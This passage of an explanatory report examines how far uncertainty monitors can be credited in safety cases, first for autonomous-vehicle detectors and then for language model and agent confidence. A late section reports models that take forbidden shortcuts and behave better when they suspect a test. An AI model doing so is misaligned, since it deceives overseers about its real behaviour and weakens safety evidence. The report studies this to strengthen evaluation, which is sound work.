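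The fallback can also fail. If the monitor misses 1% of errors and the fallback fails on 5% of the flagged ones, the vehicle fails to handle 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.95% of all errors, about six times the monitor's miss rate. That miss rate should include errors flagged too late for the car to stop.

A monitor that always raised an alarm would never miss an error, so the claim also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor causes one unnecessary emergency stop every 10 hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops leads to a rear-end collision. That adds one collision per 10,000 hours, the same rate as the unflagged errors. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks for the whole vehicle, which would include the collisions that the monitor causes.

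### Why a low calibration error is not enough

Average calibration error does not measure how likely a monitor is to miss an incorrect box. If a detector returns 10,000 boxes, all scored 0.99, and 9,900 are correct, its calibration error is zero, but a monitor that flags scores below 0.5 catches none of the 100 incorrect boxes. If a different detector scores the 9,900 correct boxes 0.6 and the 100 incorrect ones 0.4, its calibration error is 40%, but the same monitor catches every incorrect box.

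A detector can have a small average calibration error and still make many confident mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 boxes score close to 1 and are all wrong, they add only about one percentage point to the calibration error when they are in their own bin. Those 100 boxes could include every dangerous false detection in the test. The calculation also excludes missed objects, and good average calibration can hide poor calibration for small or distant pedestrians.

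Calibration helps predict how many accepted boxes are wrong. If the boxes above the threshold have an average score of 0.98, and their scores are well calibrated in the current conditions, about 2% of them are false. A developer could use this figure to estimate how often the car will brake for nothing, but not how often it will fail to brake for a person.

### How shared causes undo independence

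The formula remains correct when the detector and the monitor fail together, but only if the developer measures how often the monitor stays silent on the detector's actual errors. A monitor might flag 99% of artificially blurred images but only half of the images on which the detector misses a pedestrian, because neither network detects anything unusual in many of the latter. Multiplying the detector's error rate by the 1% measured on blurred images would then understate the residual risk by a factor of 50.

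A similar problem arises when two monitors tend to fail under the same conditions. Suppose a camera monitor and a lidar monitor each miss 10% of dangerous errors. If their failures were independent, both would miss 1% of these errors. But if a fifth of the errors happen in fog, where each monitor misses 46%, and each misses only 1% elsewhere, both miss 0.2 × 0.46² + 0.8 × 0.01² = 4.2%. That is more than four times the figure for independent failures, although each monitor still misses 10% on average. The calculation still assumes that the monitors fail independently of each other in fog.

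Shared causes also reduce the amount of evidence. If 300 flagged errors come from only 30 drives, and the monitor tends to catch either all or none of the errors in a drive, the developer effectively has 30 independent observations. If there were no drives in which the monitor missed every error, the 95% upper limit on the chance of such a drive is 9.5%, compared with the 1% limit that 300 independent errors would give.

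Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use different rules to combine independent and dependent evidence. Suppose two test campaigns each contain 150 dangerous errors, and the monitor flags all of them. Their formula converts each campaign's counts into a belief of 150/152 = 0.987 that the monitor works. If the campaigns are independent, the rule adds the counts, and belief rises to 300/302 = 0.993. If the second campaign uses the same recordings, the rule averages the evidence, and belief stays at 0.987. These numbers express confidence in a claim of the safety case, which is separate from the detector's confidence in a box.

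### What published safety cases have credited

Paterson and colleagues apply AMLAS to a road-sign detector. The safety requirements limit missed signs and false detections, and the evidence is mainly tests and formal verification. To test robustness, the developer adds increasing amounts of artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, which happens at a fog level of 0.5 in an illustrative plot. If fog in normal operation never reaches that level, the developer can argue that the detector is robust enough. This argument relies on measured performance up to that fog level and needs no confidence score, but the developer has to determine what real visibility a level of 0.5 corresponds to.

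The example also requires developers to repeat the verification on the vehicle's hardware, where a lighter software library stores the network's weights at lower precision. An uncertainty monitor would need the same check, because this kind of compression can change confidence scores without changing accuracy.

Other researchers have applied AMLAS to actual components. Borg and colleagues built a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. Paterson and colleagues report that this work emphasised the context of use and the safety requirements, along with evaluation in simulation. Hawkins and colleagues organised a case for a wildfire alert system around the two hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Both accounts focus on requirements and hazards rather than the model's confidence.

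An example from aviation is closer to a credited monitor. Denney and Pai developed a safety assurance framework for uncrewed aircraft that use neural networks to help them taxi. They derived indicators to monitor during operation and defined a recovery mechanism for each kind of problem. Recovery is easier to justify than in a car because a taxiing aircraft can usually stop where it is.

Herd and Heinemann based the performance claim for their construction-cone detector on counted errors, not on confidence scores.

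Willers and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet settled when a safety concern is sufficiently reduced, and that developers often cannot derive the necessary thresholds analytically. The German project KI Absicherung ("Safe AI"), which aimed to develop methods for safeguarding perception functions, partly funded their work.

### How much credit different positions allow

Some researchers would credit an uncertainty monitor within a bounded operating domain. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents its run-time monitor as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262, with records that link each safety goal to a formal specification and to the monitor's decisions. These records can prove that the monitor applied its rule, but finding out how many dangerous errors the rule catches still requires a test on actual errors. *Safe AI* (2022) argues more generally that uncertainty often cannot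 be eliminated, so developers must bound it enough to make the safety case convincing.

This evidence is easier to collect when the vehicle operates in a limited domain. A shuttle on one route in daylight meets fewer kinds of scene than a taxi that drives anywhere, so 300 errors can represent its conditions better. The shuttle also needs a safeguard to enforce those limits, such as a light sensor that ends automated driving at dusk.

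A more cautious position is that uncertainty estimates should count only as supporting evidence. The draft of UL 4600 fits this view because it made miss and false detection rates the minimum and everything else optional. So does the framework of Czarnecki and Salay, in which model confidence covers only one of seven factors. A developer can still use uncertainty to choose test images or detect unusual conditions, but the safety case must hold even if the estimate is wrong. This avoids the need for 300 dangerous errors, but the vehicle gets no credit for a monitor that may prevent accidents.

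Under the strictest position, a safety case can credit an uncertainty estimate only after the developer has validated it under shift. Abrecht and colleagues do not go this far, because they consider reliable uncertainty estimates key to safe decisions, but their objections support this position. They recommend special test sets to examine a network's uncertainty estimates in novel situations. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of errors by day and 30% at night, but the developer has tested it only by day. If half of the errors in use happen at night, the monitor misses 15.5% of all errors, compared with 1% in testing.

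Critics can reply that no test set covers every shift, so the strict rule could exclude every monitor. The rule becomes workable if the developer has to validate only the shifts that can occur within the permitted domain. A developer whose domain includes rain and dusk would then have to collect examples of dangerous errors in both. If the domain excludes rain and dusk, the developer has to show that the vehicle recognises them without relying on the same camera network.

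## What the perception results imply for language model confidence

Language models can also attach a confidence to their answers. A developer might use it to send doubtful answers to a person, much as a car might slow down when its detector is unsure. Detector results suggest what to test in language models, but they are not evidence about them, because the two do different work. Researchers have run several of these tests on language models directly.

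### Token probabilities, stated percentages and agreement

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a softmax gives every possible next token a probability. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" resembles a detector's class score, because the possible answers form a fixed list. Free text has no such list, and the same answer can be worded in several ways. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It is Paris" 0.4, the probability that it will answer Paris is 0.9, which is higher than the probability of either wording. A ten-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of only 0.60, even if all the alternatives mean the same thing.

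Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage instead. The model generates this number as text, and it need not match the token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

A developer can also ask a model the same question ten times and measure how often the answers agree. This resembles dropout sampling and has the same matching problem. A program must decide whether "Paris" and "the French capital" are the same answer, just as it must decide whether two boxes show the same car. Agreement is also high when the model repeats the same mistake.

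### Deciding whether an answer is right

Free text has no IoU, so a grader compares each answer with a reference. If the grader marks a correct answer wrong, the model can look overconfident, just as a detector can when it finds a car that nobody labelled. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. The grader could reject "$8.4M" when the reference was "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

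Wrong reference answers have a similar effect. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions, found poor calibration in every model it tested. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected 1,143 of its 2,500 questions. On the text-only questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points out of 100, with no change to the model. The remaining error is large, so faulty questions explain only part of the original error.

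### Training, grading and guessing

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were less well calibrated there.

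According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before post-training and less well calibrated afterwards. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Developers who adapt a pretrained backbone for a detector have a similar reason to measure calibration again.

Grading can also encourage confident errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the same guess averages −2.2, and answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main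 benchmarks to change their scoring, because developers optimise models to do well on them. Average precision creates a comparable incentive for detectors, since it is highest when the detector discards no detections.

### How current models do

The table compares stated confidence with results. The figures for Sánchez's study are averages over all answers with a stated confidence. "Hidden" means the folder also contained irrelevant documents.

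| Model and task | Mean confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 11 models from 2024 and 2025, six question sets | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, financial documents | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, hidden | 98% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5, financial documents | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5, hidden | 88% | 81% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The first row comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), which found that models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given margin. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average, but the true chance was 10%. A likely reason is that difficulty lowers accuracy more directly than it lowers confidence. The same mechanism would make a model overconfident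 when its users ask harder questions than its developers did.

Sánchez's hidden documents work like a corruption benchmark because the questions stay the same and only the surroundings get harder. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 16 to 19 points for GPT-5.6-sol and from 2 to 8 points for Fable 5. The exact changes are uncertain because the test had 41 questions and an imperfect grader.

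The last row comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026). The model listed open problems in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, then worked on them for about three weeks. Its forecasts implied that it would resolve about 54 of the 87 valid problems, but it resolved 9, with proofs and counterexamples checked in the proof language Lean.

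Part of that gap probably comes from selecting problems with high forecasts, which favours those whose forecasts were too high, just as non-maximum suppression favours boxes whose scores are too high. The ranking was still useful, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70.

Not all language models are overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Five had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105), and tended to be underconfident.

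### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent carries out a task, such as finding and fixing a software fault, in many steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Mean forecast | Tasks solved |
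|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01. But the scaling doesn't change how the forecasts are ranked, so their AUROC for telling successes from failures stayed at 0.58, little better than chance. A developer could therefore report almost perfect calibration for a monitor that hardly distinguishes working code from broken code.

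Safety monitors need to be tested on the errors that matter, and the forecasts were often high for tasks that failed. A monitor that flagged every forecast below 70% would have missed 72% of the failed tasks. Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs would have reduced this to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this prompt lowered forecasts almost equally for working and broken code, so raising the threshold could have had much the same effect. These were ordinary software failures, and a safety case would need the miss rate for dangerous ones.

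Using several models does not guarantee independent checks. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how models' forecasts of their own success affect their decisions. They offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing, with half the tasks within the model's ability. The models' choices roughly fitted their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 changed little and roughly broke even.

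More information did not reliably help. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked through longer tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when a second copy of the model watched the work. Claude Opus 4.5's mean forecast fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell for both successful and failed tasks. A calibration result for one way of asking for a model's confidence may therefore not hold for another.

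### Corrections on unfamiliar questions

Corrections fitted on one set of questions can weaken or fail on another, as they do for detectors. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested corrections based on agreement among a model's own answers. The main version had a calibration error of 0.08 when the language of the questions changed, against 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant based on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar questions but did worse than no correction when the kind of mathematics changed.

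Training a model to state its confidence more accurately has similar limits. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on science and general-knowledge questions. Calibration was better than with the comparison methods, but clear errors remained.

Direct evidence therefore supports calibrating a model under the conditions where it will be used, but this is harder for a general chatbot, whose users can ask about anything. A tool that answers questions about one company's insurance policies in one language has more predictable inputs, much like a shuttle on a fixed route.

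Conformal prediction still has this requirement. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposes next actions for a robot, and the KnowNo method uses conformal prediction to choose which to keep. The robot acts if one option remains and asks a person if several do. Suppose the calibrated cutoff is 0.2, and a person asks for "the cup" when two are on the table. If the model assigns a probability of 0.55 to the red cup and 0.40 to the blue cup, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks.

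The list of options gives KnowNo the fixed set of outcomes that free text lacks. But the coverage guarantee still requires the calibration tasks and new tasks to be exchangeable. If people in a new home give vaguer instructions, the robot may act on a wrong option more often than the chosen rate allows. And if the list contains neither the right action nor "none of these", no cutoff can recover a correct option.

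### Subgroups and omissions

Averages can hide calibration errors in language models too. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated overall. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) asked a small model for people's birth dates and found that the average error looked acceptable, but confidence was far off for rarely mentioned people and for Asian nationalities. Such errors are harder to check for in language models than in detectors, because developers can group boxes by size and position, but free-text questions can be grouped in countless ways.

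Omissions are more complicated. If a summary of a patient's records leaves out an allergy, no token represents the missing fact, just as a missed pedestrian has no box. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context. Only 5.7% first stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. Across all questions in the study, 75% of wrong answers expressed no doubt.

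Unlike a detector's box score, a language model's confidence can cover the whole task, including what is missing. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a code change added a field in one place but missed another place that needed it. The model given ordinary review instructions estimated an 85% chance that the change would work, while the model told to find problems noticed the omission and estimated 25%, and the change failed. Such a score can therefore reflect an omission, but only if the model notices it.

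### Models that suspect a test

Test evidence about language models has a further weakness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes Anthropic's November 2026 findings about its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during simulated situations, and a judge scored each transcript. The judge linked a choice the model made to an internal belief that the situation was a test in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changes behaviour.

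A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results, which peralice calls very tentative, come from one environment. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

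A detector can also perform differently in tests if the test images differ from those on the road. The difference can go either way, because a detector doesn't try to perform better when an image looks like a test. A language model that recognises tests may behave better in them, which would make the results look systematically too good. Neither finding above concerns stated confidence, so it is an open question whether a model's calibration changes when it suspects a test. A developer could ask the same questions with and without signs of a test and compare the results, then check a sample from ordinary use for overlooked cues.

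Published safety arguments already treat models' awareness of testing as a limitation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its main claims about misalignment, meaning harmful goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend, include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Its listed limitations include that awareness of testing may be more common than Anthropic believes.

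For financial and other regulated work, Sánchez recommends against relying on stated confidence and instead asks for a "receipt" for each claim, a link to the source passage that a person can check. In the test with only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, and the grader marked 21 of them wrong. A rule that sent answers with confidence below 90% to a person would have caught none of those 21.
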